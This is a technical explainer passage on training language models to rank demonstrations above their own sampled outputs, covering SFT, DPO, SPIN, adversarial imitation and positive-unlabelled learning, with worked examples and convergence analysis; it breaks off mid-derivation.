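# Training a language model to rank demonstrations above all of its own outputs, and the effects beyond the demonstrations

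## How demonstrations are turned into comparisons with the model's own outputs

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, and much of this training relies on demonstrations, which are responses that an expert (a person or a stronger model) has written or chosen as examples of what to do.

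The simplest way to use a demonstration is to train the model to imitate it. Other methods sample the model's own answers to the demonstrated prompts and train the model to rank the demonstration above all of them. Nobody checks whether the sampled answers are worse, and some are as good or better. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and about how the training affects responses and prompts that the demonstrations don't cover.

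### Supervised fine-tuning

The imitation step goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. A well-known early case is InstructGPT, for which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write the responses they wanted from the model. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses. The training minimises

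$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the demonstration for it, the average runs over the demonstrated set, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$ when given $x$. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it this way, as a probability distribution over responses. A demonstration to which the policy gives probability 0.30 contributes a loss of about 1.20; at probability 0.90 the loss is about 0.11.

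The SFT loss is lowest when the policy's distribution equals the distribution the demonstrations came from. Equivalently, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, SFT minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between expert and model. The demonstration is the only response in the loss formula, so other responses lose probability only because the total must stay at one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, consider this a defect because the model sees good responses but never sees what to avoid.

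### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, so it includes a worse response that a demonstration lacks. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite apology with a new deadline. The preference pair adds a worse answer, which tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

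For InstructGPT, labellers ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings. Reinforcement learning then pushed the policy towards responses with a high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability, so equal scores give 50% and a one-point lead for $y_w$ gives about 73%.

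Next they consider the policy that earns the highest reward while paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is usually the model as it stood after SFT. For that policy the reward works out to

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is intractable to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the DPO loss. It is easiest to read with a shorthand for the scaled log ratio of a response's two probabilities,

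$$u_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

which turns the loss into

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(y_w) - u_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

In these formulas, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the dispreferred one, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely training keeps the policy to the reference model. The implicit reward of a response $y$ is $u_\theta(y)$, which is positive if the response has become more probable since training began and negative if it has become less probable.

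Each update pushes up the log probability of $y_w$ and pushes down that of $y_l$. The step is scaled by a weight, the sigmoid $\sigma$ of the dispreferred response's implicit reward minus the preferred one's, which is large when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half, regardless of how good its responses are. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, which matters for much of the later dispute. The loss can therefore fall while both responses lose probability, provided the dispreferred one loses more.

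### Discriminators

The other way to use a comparison is to train a second network on it, a discriminator that classifies samples as demonstrations or model outputs. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) brought this method from image generation to imitation learning and used it to train policies for simulated physical control tasks. Training alternates between teaching the discriminator to separate the expert's behaviour from the learner's and using reinforcement learning to reward the learner for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

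Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, built a version for text. Their setting is distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher's answers. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that assigns a single score $D$ to a response, and it minimises

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(D(x, y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(x, y_{\text{student}})\big)\big].$$

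This is the Bradley–Terry form again, with a separate network's score in place of DPO's log ratio. The student then receives $D$ as its reward, and the discriminator in this role is also called a critic. Newer systems use variants of this arrangement. *GLARE* (2026), which forecasts how a meeting will continue, ranks one positive response above samples from the current model. The method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives the discriminator only a fixed set of features that a practitioner picks, and can use its score just to choose the best of several responses.

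In all of these methods, the training labels indicate where a response came from. The discriminator may or may not learn anything about quality from them.

### The labelling rule

For each demonstrated prompt $x$ with demonstration $y^E$, these methods sample a response $y'$ from the model and store the pair with $y^E$ as preferred and $y'$ as dispreferred. They then minimise the DPO loss on the stored pairs or train a discriminator on them. This all-negative labelling, which marks every sample as worse than the demonstration, changes the data but not the loss functions. In the DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, both responses come from the model and a person picks the better one, whereas here one response comes from the expert and is automatically marked as preferred.

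SODA is a simple example. It treats answers from GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, as preferred and answers from a much smaller student model, sampled before any fine-tuning, as dispreferred. After a brief warm-up on the teacher's answers, it trains the student with ordinary DPO, without a filter or judge. SODA samples the student only once, while other methods keep sampling as the model changes (a response from the current model is called an on-policy sample). Self-play fine-tuning, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), draws new samples in each round from the previous round's model. DITTO, from *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), also ranks the outputs of later checkpoints above those of earlier ones.

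SODA justifies labeling the teacher's response as the better one by the gap in ability, calling the student's responses "almost strictly inferior" to the teacher's. That is believable for the smallest students and less so for the largest. Chi and colleagues used the same teacher and the same model families, with GPT-4o as the grader. On held-out chat prompts, the teacher scored 51.7 and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 50.0 before any distillation. On the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, the same untrained student scored 50.0 and the teacher 49.9. These averages don't show how often the student gave the better answer to a given prompt, but gaps this small are hard to reconcile with near-total inferiority. Shaikh and colleagues rely on the weaker claim that the expert's expected reward is at least as high as any other policy's, which can be true even if many individual pairs are labeled wrongly.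 They acknowledge that such comparisons come from policies rather than from individual examples.

A false negative is a good output that the rule has marked as bad. In most writing tasks nobody knows how common these are, because measuring them would require the judge that the method leaves out. Spreadsheet formulas are an exception, because a computer can run them and compare the results. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) found that 15–20% of the formulas a model generated in each round returned the same result as the reference formula but were written differently, such as A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 where the reference had SUM(A1:A5). Two formulas can agree on one table by accident, so the true rate may be a little lower. For comparison, Xie also built a set of judged pairs, in which GPT-4.1 chose the better formula whenever the results matched. The model's formula was judged better in 28.8% of the pairs, and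 the rule would have marked all of these as worse than the reference. This figure would probably be lower with demonstrations from carefully chosen experts, because the references in this dataset came from the web and many were clumsy.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, also tried the rule in safety training, for a small chat model at the video company Bilibili. They paired a human-written refusal, as the preferred response, with the model's own reply. They dropped the scheme because it inflated the refusal rate and caused the model to forget other abilities, though they give no measurements. They attribute these side effects to the human refusals being very improbable under the model. The side effects did not appear when they used refusals written by the model as the preferred responses.

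### Three meanings of "off the demonstrated set"

Arguments about side effects often run together three different things that a set of demonstrations can leave out.

The demonstrations leave out other possible responses to the same prompts. Training acts on these responses directly, because the method samples them from the model. Ho and Ermon recognized the difficulty early, noting that with a finite number of demonstrations, a policy that matched the data exactly would never take an action the expert did not happen to show, "simply due to lack of data".

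The training pairs also leave out new prompts of the same kind, so training can affect the model's responses to them only through the parameters that all prompts share. Ouyang and colleagues tested this case with prompts from customers who were absent from the training data, and Chi and colleagues tested it with 500 conversations held back from the collection they trained on.

Other test prompts differ in kind from the training prompts. For InstructGPT, these included questions about code and instructions in languages other than English, both very rare in the fine-tuning data. Chi and colleagues used three outside collections, Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna, but these consist of fairly ordinary instructions and so differ only modestly from the training prompts.

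A result about one of these is weak evidence about the others. A method could make the model stop giving other good answers to a demonstrated prompt without affecting its answers to unrelated prompts. It could also raise scores on held-out conversations while making the model refuse too often elsewhere.

### One prompt with four answers

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, and the expert would write either A or B, equally often. The dataset has only one demonstration for this prompt, which happens to be A.

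| Answer | Quality | Model's probability | Expert's probability | Demonstrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 0.30 | 0.50 | yes |
| B | as good as A | 0.40 | 0.50 | no |
| C | poor | 0.25 | 0 | no |
| D | nonsense | 0.05 | 0 | no |

If supervised fine-tuning uses this prompt alone, its loss is lowest when A has probability 1. Plain imitation therefore also eliminates B eventually, so a lost alternative is not always due to the negatives. If the dataset had contained A and B equally often, the loss would be lowest with each at probability one half.

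If we draw 100 samples, on average 30 are A, 40 are B, 25 are C and 5 are D, and the labelling rule marks all 100 as worse than the demonstration, A. The 30 pairs that compare A with itself have no effect because the two terms in the loss cancel. Of the other 70, 40 rank A above B, so 57% of the pairs that affect training are false negatives, even though the rule labels every C and D correctly.

All pairs have the same weight in the first DPO step. If each answer has its own adjustable score, that step pushes an answer down in proportion to how often the model writes it: 0.40 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.05 for D. The good alternative, B, is therefore pushed down eight times as hard as the nonsense, D. These numbers assume a model that is already competent. If a weak model wrote C most of the time, most of the pairs would rank the answers correctly. The example also covers only one prompt, so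 it illustrates only the effects on other responses to a demonstrated prompt. In practice, the harmless A-against-A pairs are rare because long responses almost never repeat word for word.

The literature supports four views of this situation. One is that the labels are harmless in the limit. Chen, Deng and colleagues give the theoretical basis for this view by proving that self-play training stops changing the model only when the model's distribution equals the demonstrator's. A second view is that B, C and D are unlabelled, some good and some bad. The robotics paper *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) similarly warns that a single demonstration can penalise an equally valid way to do the task, and it compares each attempt with several. A third view is that pushing down any response is dangerous, even if only C and D are pushed down, because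 nothing in the loss controls where the lost probability goes. The fourth is that the contrast is worth its drawbacks, especially when there are only a handful of demonstrations and imitation alone would soon overfit them.

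## The view that the labels are harmless because training stops at the demonstrator's distribution

If training on all-negative labels settles only when the model writes each response exactly as often as the demonstrator does, a good answer can lose thousands of comparisons during training and still end up with the right probability. Chen and colleagues built self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) on this idea, and its mathematics is better than you would expect from such crude labels.

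### The game behind SPIN

Each round of SPIN is a game between two versions of the same model. The opponent is the model from the previous round, $\pi_t$, which writes a response $y'$ to every demonstrated prompt. The main player is a scoring function $f$ that should give the demonstration $y$ a higher score than $y'$. If $\pi_E$ is the distribution that the demonstrator's responses come from, the main player minimises

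$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E,\; y' \sim \pi_t}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the demonstration outscores the sample. Chen and colleagues considered maximising the average margin, but this margin has no upper bound, and continued training would drive the scores of the model's own answers towards minus infinity. The logistic loss $\ell$ flattens as the margin grows.

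The opponent then improves. It looks for a distribution $\pi$ whose responses score well under $f$, minus a penalty for moving away from the previous round:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The positive number $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. As in the derivation of DPO, this problem has an exact solution, in which $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_t(y \mid x)\exp(f(x,y)/\lambda)$. Chen and colleagues run that formula backwards. If they restrict the main player to scores of the form $f = \lambda \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, the opponent's best reply is $\pi_\theta$ itself. One model can therefore play both parts, and the two steps merge into a single loss:

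$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and the previous round's model as the reference model.

### What the best possible score measures

Take any two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt. They turn up with $a$ as the demonstration and $b$ as the sample with probability $P = \pi_E(a)\pi_t(b)$, and the other way round with probability $Q = \pi_E(b)\pi_t(a)$. Together the two cases contribute $P\,\ell(m) + Q\,\ell(-m)$ to the loss, where $m = f(a) - f(b)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $m = \log(P/Q)$. The only scores that satisfy this for every pair at once are

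$$f^*(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends on the prompt alone and cancels in every comparison. The ideal score is thus the logarithm of a density ratio, the response's probability under the demonstrator divided by its probability under the model. Quality appears nowhere in it. A low score means only that the response is more common in the model than in the demonstrator.

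The earlier example with four answers shows how this keeps a good answer from being scored too low. The model wrote A with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.40. Suppose the dataset contains many demonstrations for this prompt, half of them A and half B, matching how often the expert writes each. Out of 100 pairs, about 20 rank A above B and 15 rank B above A. Taking $c(x)$ as zero, the ideal scores are 0.51 for A, 0.22 for B, and minus infinity for C and D, which the expert never writes. B loses more comparisons to A than it wins, but its score is still positive because it also appears as a demonstration and is ranked above C and D whenever it is paired with them. These wins offset the false negatives in the data by the right amount.

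Chen and colleagues' theorem 5.2 concerns the point where training stops. If $\pi_t$ already equals $\pi_E$, either response in a pair is equally likely to be the one labelled as the demonstration. A model that opened up a margin $m$ between them would incur a loss of $\ell(m)$ half the time and $\ell(-m)$ the other half. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average is never below $\ell(0)$, the loss with no margin. So no change to the model lowers the expected loss, whatever the value of $\lambda$, and the expected update is zero even though the labels are random. The theorem also states that if $\pi_t$ differs from $\pi_E$, there is some $\lambda$ for which the current model does not minimise the loss. Both results assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly, and neither shows that training reaches that setting.

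Generative adversarial imitation learning has the same resting point, though it uses a separate discriminator. Ho and Ermon show that the discriminator's best achievable score equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between learner and expert. The policy is trained to reduce this divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only when they match. (Their objective can also include a bonus for randomness, which shifts the resting point a little, but they switched it off for all but one of their tasks.) In the example, the ideal discriminator would give A a probability of 0.63 of being a demonstration, B 0.56, and C and D zero. As the policy improves, the probabilities for A and B both move to one half. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that a discriminator that outputs one half everywhere is uninformative,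 so the reward stops pushing the policy in any direction once the match is perfect.

SPIN closely resembles this kind of game. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, recast it as one, with the model's own log ratio serving as the discriminator. Ho and Ermon's theory concerns sequences of states and actions, but answering a prompt is a single choice, so the model only has to match the distribution of responses.

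The clearest argument that the labels are harmless comes from an older statistical method. In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) wanted to fit probability models whose normalising constant was impractical to compute. They trained a classifier to separate real data from artificial noise of known density, and built the model they wanted to fit into the classifier's score. They proved that, with unlimited data, the classifier does best exactly when the model equals the true density, provided the noise can occur wherever the data can. The noise in this method is a reference for comparison, not bad data. They advise choosing noise that resembles the data, because a classifier can tell data from very different noise without learning much about the data's structure.

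By that standard, a model's own samples are a sensible choice of noise, and they become a better one as the model improves. However, when the noise matches the data exactly and the two samples are equally large, the estimate has twice the variance of maximum likelihood, the statistical principle behind supervised fine-tuning. With ten noise samples for every data point, the factor falls to 1.1. On this theory, false negatives increase the variance of the estimate but don't bias it.

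Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the method directly to self-play in *SPACE*. Their loss classifies each response separately as a demonstration or a sample. They prove that the loss is minimized at the demonstrator's distribution and that a model that reaches this distribution stays there. They motivate their approach partly by claiming that the SPIN loss becomes constant once samples resemble demonstrations, so that any parameters are optimal. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) raises a similar concern about vanishing gaps. SPACE's claim is correct if every pair contains the same response twice. But if the two distributions match and still spread over several answers, most pairs contain two different responses, and by the convexity argument above, the expected loss has a strict minimum at the current model. This objection to the equilibrium itself seems to me weaker than the problems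 with $\lambda$ and finite data discussed below.

### The first step is a supervised step

A second argument for harmlessness does not depend on reaching any equilibrium. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one whatever the parameters are, so for samples drawn from the current model

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big] = \sum_{y'} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

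At the start of a SPIN round every pair has a weight of one half, as in DPO. If $g_\theta(y)$ stands for the gradient of a response's log probability, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[g_\theta(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g_\theta(y')\big]\Big).$$

The second term averages to zero, leaving the gradient of supervised fine-tuning multiplied by $\lambda/2$. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, proved the corresponding result for noise-contrastive estimation. If the noise source is a fresh copy of the model at every step, the expected gradient is half the maximum-likelihood gradient.

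This changes the interpretation of the earlier example, where A was the only demonstration and the first step pushed B down eight times as hard as D. That difference seemed to be damage from the false negatives. The table gives the first step's push on each answer's score, without the factor $\lambda/2$, and the figures are the same for SPIN and supervised fine-tuning.

| Answer | Only A demonstrated | A and B demonstrated equally often |
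|---|---|---|
| A | +0.70 | +0.20 |
| B | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| D | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Plain imitation of A pushes B down by the same 0.40, because B's share has to shrink as A's grows. In expectation, the false negatives don't add to this push, but they add noise because each update uses only a small batch (64 pairs in SPIN).

The result holds only when the model itself is the classifier, as in SPIN. Goodfellow also showed that no choice of discriminator gives the generator in an adversarial network the maximum-likelihood gradient, so the argument doesn't apply to methods that train a separate critic and use its score as a reward.

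It is also exact only for the first update. After that, the samples still come from $\pi_t$, but the gradient is taken at the updated model $\pi_\theta$. Suppose, as a simplification, that all pairs keep equal weights. Supervised fine-tuning would then push the score of an answer $k$ in proportion to $\pi_E(k) - \pi_\theta(k)$, which shrinks to zero as the model approaches the demonstrator. SPIN would push it in proportion to $\pi_E(k) - \pi_t(k)$, which doesn't depend on the current model, so the push would stay the same even after the model had reached the demonstrator and gone past. In SPIN itself, the push stops only because the weights shrink for pairs the model already ranks correctly.

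SPIN samples once per round and makes two training passes over the resulting pairs. With 50,000 pairs in batches of 64, the first round has about 1,560 updates, and the equivalence holds only for the first. From the second round on, half of the sampled responses are also one round older than the rest.

A developer could restore the equivalence by renewing both the samples and the reference model before every update. The sampled answers would then neither help nor harm on average, and supervised fine-tuning would give the same expected update with less noise and no sampling. If SPIN improves on further supervised fine-tuning, as Chen and colleagues' benchmark scores indicate, the improvement has to come from the later updates or from other differences in the training set-up.

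### Overshoot when λ is small

For the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues' theorem 5.4 describes where a full round ends. If training finds the exact minimum and the model can represent it, the new model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

The exponent comes from the form of the score. The ideal score is the log density ratio, and SPIN writes a score as $\lambda$ times a change in log probability. To reach the same score with $\lambda = 0.1$, the model has to change its log probabilities ten times as much as with $\lambda = 1$.

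The results below apply the formula to answers A and B. They illustrate the theorem and are not figures from Chen and colleagues. The model initially writes A and B in the ratio 3 to 4, while the expert writes them equally often. The expert never writes C or D, so their probabilities fall to zero after one exact round at any $\lambda$.

| λ | A after round 1 | A after round 2 | A after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
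| 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the model matches the demonstrator's distribution after one round. With $\lambda = 0.1$, each correction is ten times too large. The first round corrects a slight shortage of A by raising its probability to 0.93, which leaves 0.07 for B. The next round then reduces the probability of A to about one in 13 billion.

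The general rule takes one line. Let $d_t$ be the model's log ratio between two answers minus the demonstrator's log ratio between them, so that $d_t = 0$ means the model has the balance right. Theorem 5.4 implies

$$d_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) d_t.$$

The error shrinks each round only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda > 1/2$. If $\lambda \geq 1$, the model never overshoots. If $\lambda$ is between 1/2 and 1, it overshoots by less each round. At exactly 1/2 it oscillates forever, and below 1/2 the oscillations grow.

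This threshold follows from the theorem. The closest published result is a lemma by Li and colleagues, who prove that if $\lambda$ is at least 1, the KL divergence from demonstrator to model shrinks in every round by a factor of at most $1 - 1/\lambda$. They omit this condition when they conclude that SPIN contracts towards the demonstrator.

SPIN, as its developers ran it, does not meet the condition. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$, which their appendix calls $\beta$, to 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the fourth. They raised it because, they write, a larger $\lambda$ makes training more stable near the target. But if the earlier rounds had reached their minima, a last round at 5.0 would have removed only a fifth of the error in the log ratio.

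Nothing so dramatic happened, probably because training stopped long before any minimum. In terms of log probabilities, the demonstrator lies one tenth of the way from the old model to the exact solution for $\lambda = 0.1$. A run that starts in the supervised direction and stops early can therefore end near the demonstrator, even though the minimum of its loss is far beyond. SPIN used a tiny learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and later $10^{-7}$, and made two passes over the data in each round. Extra passes in the first round left the benchmark scores roughly level, so either the overshoot stayed small or those benchmarks are insensitive to the loss of an alternative like B. In either case, the stopping time helps determine how far the model moves, a role the theory assigns to $\lambda$, and the theorems don't specify when to stop.

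There are ways to avoid the overshoot. The simplest is to set $\lambda$ to 1, and the SPACE loss in effect does so, because its score is the plain log ratio with no multiplier. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) instead ties the model to its starting point, by using as reference a geometric mixture of the previous round's model and the base model, with weights $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$. If the samples still come from the previous round, the exact update becomes

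$$d_{t+1} = \left(\alpha - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) d_t + (1 - \alpha)\, d_0,$$

where $d_0$ is the base model's error. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ the factor on $d_t$ is −9.5, slightly worse than the −9 of ordinary SPIN. Where this version does converge, it settles between the base model and the demonstrator. The anchor may well steady real training, which never solves a round exactly, but it gives up the property that the harmlessness argument relies on.

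Li and colleagues also prove a guarantee for many rounds of a related game with bounded scores, but it applies only to the average of the models from all rounds. That average can be right even when every individual model is wrong. In the $\lambda = 0.1$ row of the table, for example, the models alternate between nearly all A and nearly all B, so their average is close to half A and half B. Developers use the last model, which Li and colleagues acknowledge their theorem doesn't cover.

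### One demonstration per prompt

The equilibrium argument uses $\pi_E$, the full distribution of what the demonstrator might write, but datasets seldom contain anything like it. SPIN's dataset has one response per prompt, often several paragraphs long. In the example, B was safe only because it was the demonstration half the time. If A is the only demonstration, B never wins a comparison on this prompt, and the density ratio implied by the data is infinite for A against every other answer, good or bad.

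Even a model that assigned probability 0.9 to every token of a 200-token demonstration would reproduce the whole text only about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Each prompt therefore supplies two different texts, with the demonstration always ranked above the model's output. A sufficiently flexible model can rank all these pairs correctly with arbitrarily large margins, so the pairs are separable in the classification sense. The loss on a pair with margin $m$, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, keeps falling as $m$ grows but never reaches zero, so the total loss has no minimum at any finite parameter values. The convexity argument for a resting point doesn't apply here, because it requires some pairs to occur in both orders.

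Gutmann and Hyvärinen describe the same limit for their own objective, which reaches its upper bound only when the classifier separates data from noise perfectly. The amount of data protects their method, since their consistency theorem holds the number of parameters fixed and lets the sample grow. By contrast, SPIN trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 50,000 demonstrations, about 140,000 parameters per demonstration.

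Supervised fine-tuning on one demonstration per prompt has no finite minimum either, since its loss approaches zero only as the demonstration's probability approaches one. The SPIN loss on separable pairs, however, can approach zero without raising the demonstration's probability, because, like the DPO loss, it depends only on the margin.

The best reply is that the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. An expert who answers one prompt in the style of A may answer the next in the style of B. If the network learns styles rather than individual texts, B-like answers win on some prompts and lose on others, so wins and losses balance across the dataset even though they don't on a single prompt. The first-step argument also still holds, because it requires fresh samples but not many demonstrations. How well this reply holds depends on whether training stops before the network can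 distinguish individual pairs.

One measurement suggests that training may not always stop in time. In Li and colleagues' SPIN runs, the size of the gradient began near $10^4$ and quickly fell to about $10^{-4}$. Separated pairs would produce this fall because their weights go to zero. If the model had matched the demonstrator instead, its pairs would keep a weight of one half, and individual batches would still produce sizeable gradients, though these would cancel out across batches. If the weights account for the whole fall, the typical margin had reached about 19, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the log probabilities of demonstration and sample had moved apart by about 190. Spread over two responses of 256 tokens, the length limit in those experiments, that is less than 0.4 per token.

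## The view that model outputs are unlabelled, not negative

A developer who collects demonstrations usually wants good answers and doesn't mind if the model writes B more often than the expert would. Matching the expert's distribution is then stricter than necessary, and labelling B as worse is wrong. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, make this argument against the discriminator in generative adversarial imitation learning. They treat a demonstration as an example of success at a task. A robot that has barely begun to learn nearly always fails, so its attempts can serve as examples of failure. Once it has learned something, its attempts include both successes and failures, and Xu and Denil propose training the discriminator on them as an unlabelled mixture. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise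 Small Models*, apply the idea to language models. They ask a teacher model for one answer per prompt and treat the student's own samples as unlabelled, because some may be correct but different from the teacher's answer.

Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data, or PU learning. The learner gets some examples that certainly belong to a class and a pool of others that may or may not. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes the problem in a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. A biologist asked for proteins outside this group can only offer all other proteins, and some of those belong in the database too. The paper's test pool held 4,906 records from a general protein database, and a manual check found that 348 of them, or 7%, were positive. This share of positives is the class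 prior. In the example with four answers, it is 0.70, the model's combined probability for A and B.

### When the naive labels still rank answers correctly

Suppose a pool contains good and bad responses, and someone has labelled some of the good ones. Let $g = 1$ if a response is good and $s = 1$ if it carries a label. Elkan and Noto assume that every good response has the same chance $c$ of carrying a label, whatever it looks like. Under this random-labelling assumption, which they call "selected completely at random",

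$$P(s=1 \mid y) = P(g=1 \mid y)\,P(s=1 \mid g=1, y) = c\,P(g=1 \mid y).$$

The first step holds because bad responses are never labelled. A classifier that treats every unlabelled response as negative learns the left-hand side. Its scores equal the probability that a response is good multiplied by $c$, so they still rank responses by that probability, and dividing by $c$ recovers it. Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ as the classifier's average score on labelled examples held back from training. In a simulation with a true $c$ of 0.2, they got 0.193 from only 20 such examples.

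An adversarial discriminator works on a pool of this kind. Say it receives equal numbers of demonstrations and model outputs, and let $q$ be the class prior, the share of outputs that are good. If good outputs follow a distribution $p_+$ and bad ones $p_-$, the model's distribution is

$$\pi(y) = q\,p_+(y) + (1-q)\,p_-(y).$$

Under random labelling the demonstrations also follow $p_+$, so the best possible discriminator gives a response the score

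$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_+(y)}{p_+(y) + \pi(y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y) + q}, \qquad h(y) = \frac{q\,p_+(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

where $h(y)$ is the probability that an output $y$ is good. The score rises with $h$, so the order survives here as well. Even a response that is certainly good, with $h = 1$, scores only $1/(1+q)$.

This ceiling falls as the model improves. It is 0.91 when 10% of the outputs are good, 0.59 at 70%, 0.53 at 90% and 0.5 at 100%. Xu and Denil trace overfitting to the stage of training when success or failure no longer separates demonstrations from model outputs well. A flexible discriminator can still lower its loss then by using irrelevant features, such as the lighting in a robot's camera images. In text, it could use punctuation or favourite phrases.

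The pairwise losses of DPO and SPIN behave similarly. If the demonstrations follow $p_+$, the density ratio in their ideal score equals $h(y)/q$, and the score becomes $\log h(y) - \log q$. The second term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in each comparison. Random labelling is therefore the condition under which a score for authorship is also a score for quality.

This condition is demanding because the expert would have to write what a developer would get by sampling the model many times and keeping only the good answers. Even the four-answer example violates it slightly. The expert doesn't write A and B in the model's ratio of 3 to 4, which is why the ideal discriminator gave A a score of 0.63, above the ceiling of 0.59. Real experts violate the condition much more. For instance, the human-written refusals in Bilibili's safety training were very improbable under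 the model.

Developers who know the class prior can check whether the labelling is random. If it is, the best discriminator classifies every good response as a demonstration and so misclassifies a share $q$ of the outputs. With equal numbers from both sources, its accuracy on fresh data cannot exceed $1 - q/2$, which is 65% in the example. A discriminator that does better must be using information about who wrote the response, beyond its quality. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* describes a related bias in performance measured on labelled against unlabelled data and corrects it with the class prior.

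### Subtracting the good outputs from the negative loss

PU learning also offers a way to train on good against bad without a single example known to be bad. The derivation starts from the mixture formula. Rearranged, it gives $(1-q)\,p_-(y) = \pi(y) - q\,p_+(y)$, so averages over bad outputs follow from averages over all outputs and averages over good ones. Let $\ell_+$ be the loss for scoring a response when the correct label is "good" and $\ell_-$ the loss when it is "bad". The expected loss, or risk, of a scoring function $f$ is then

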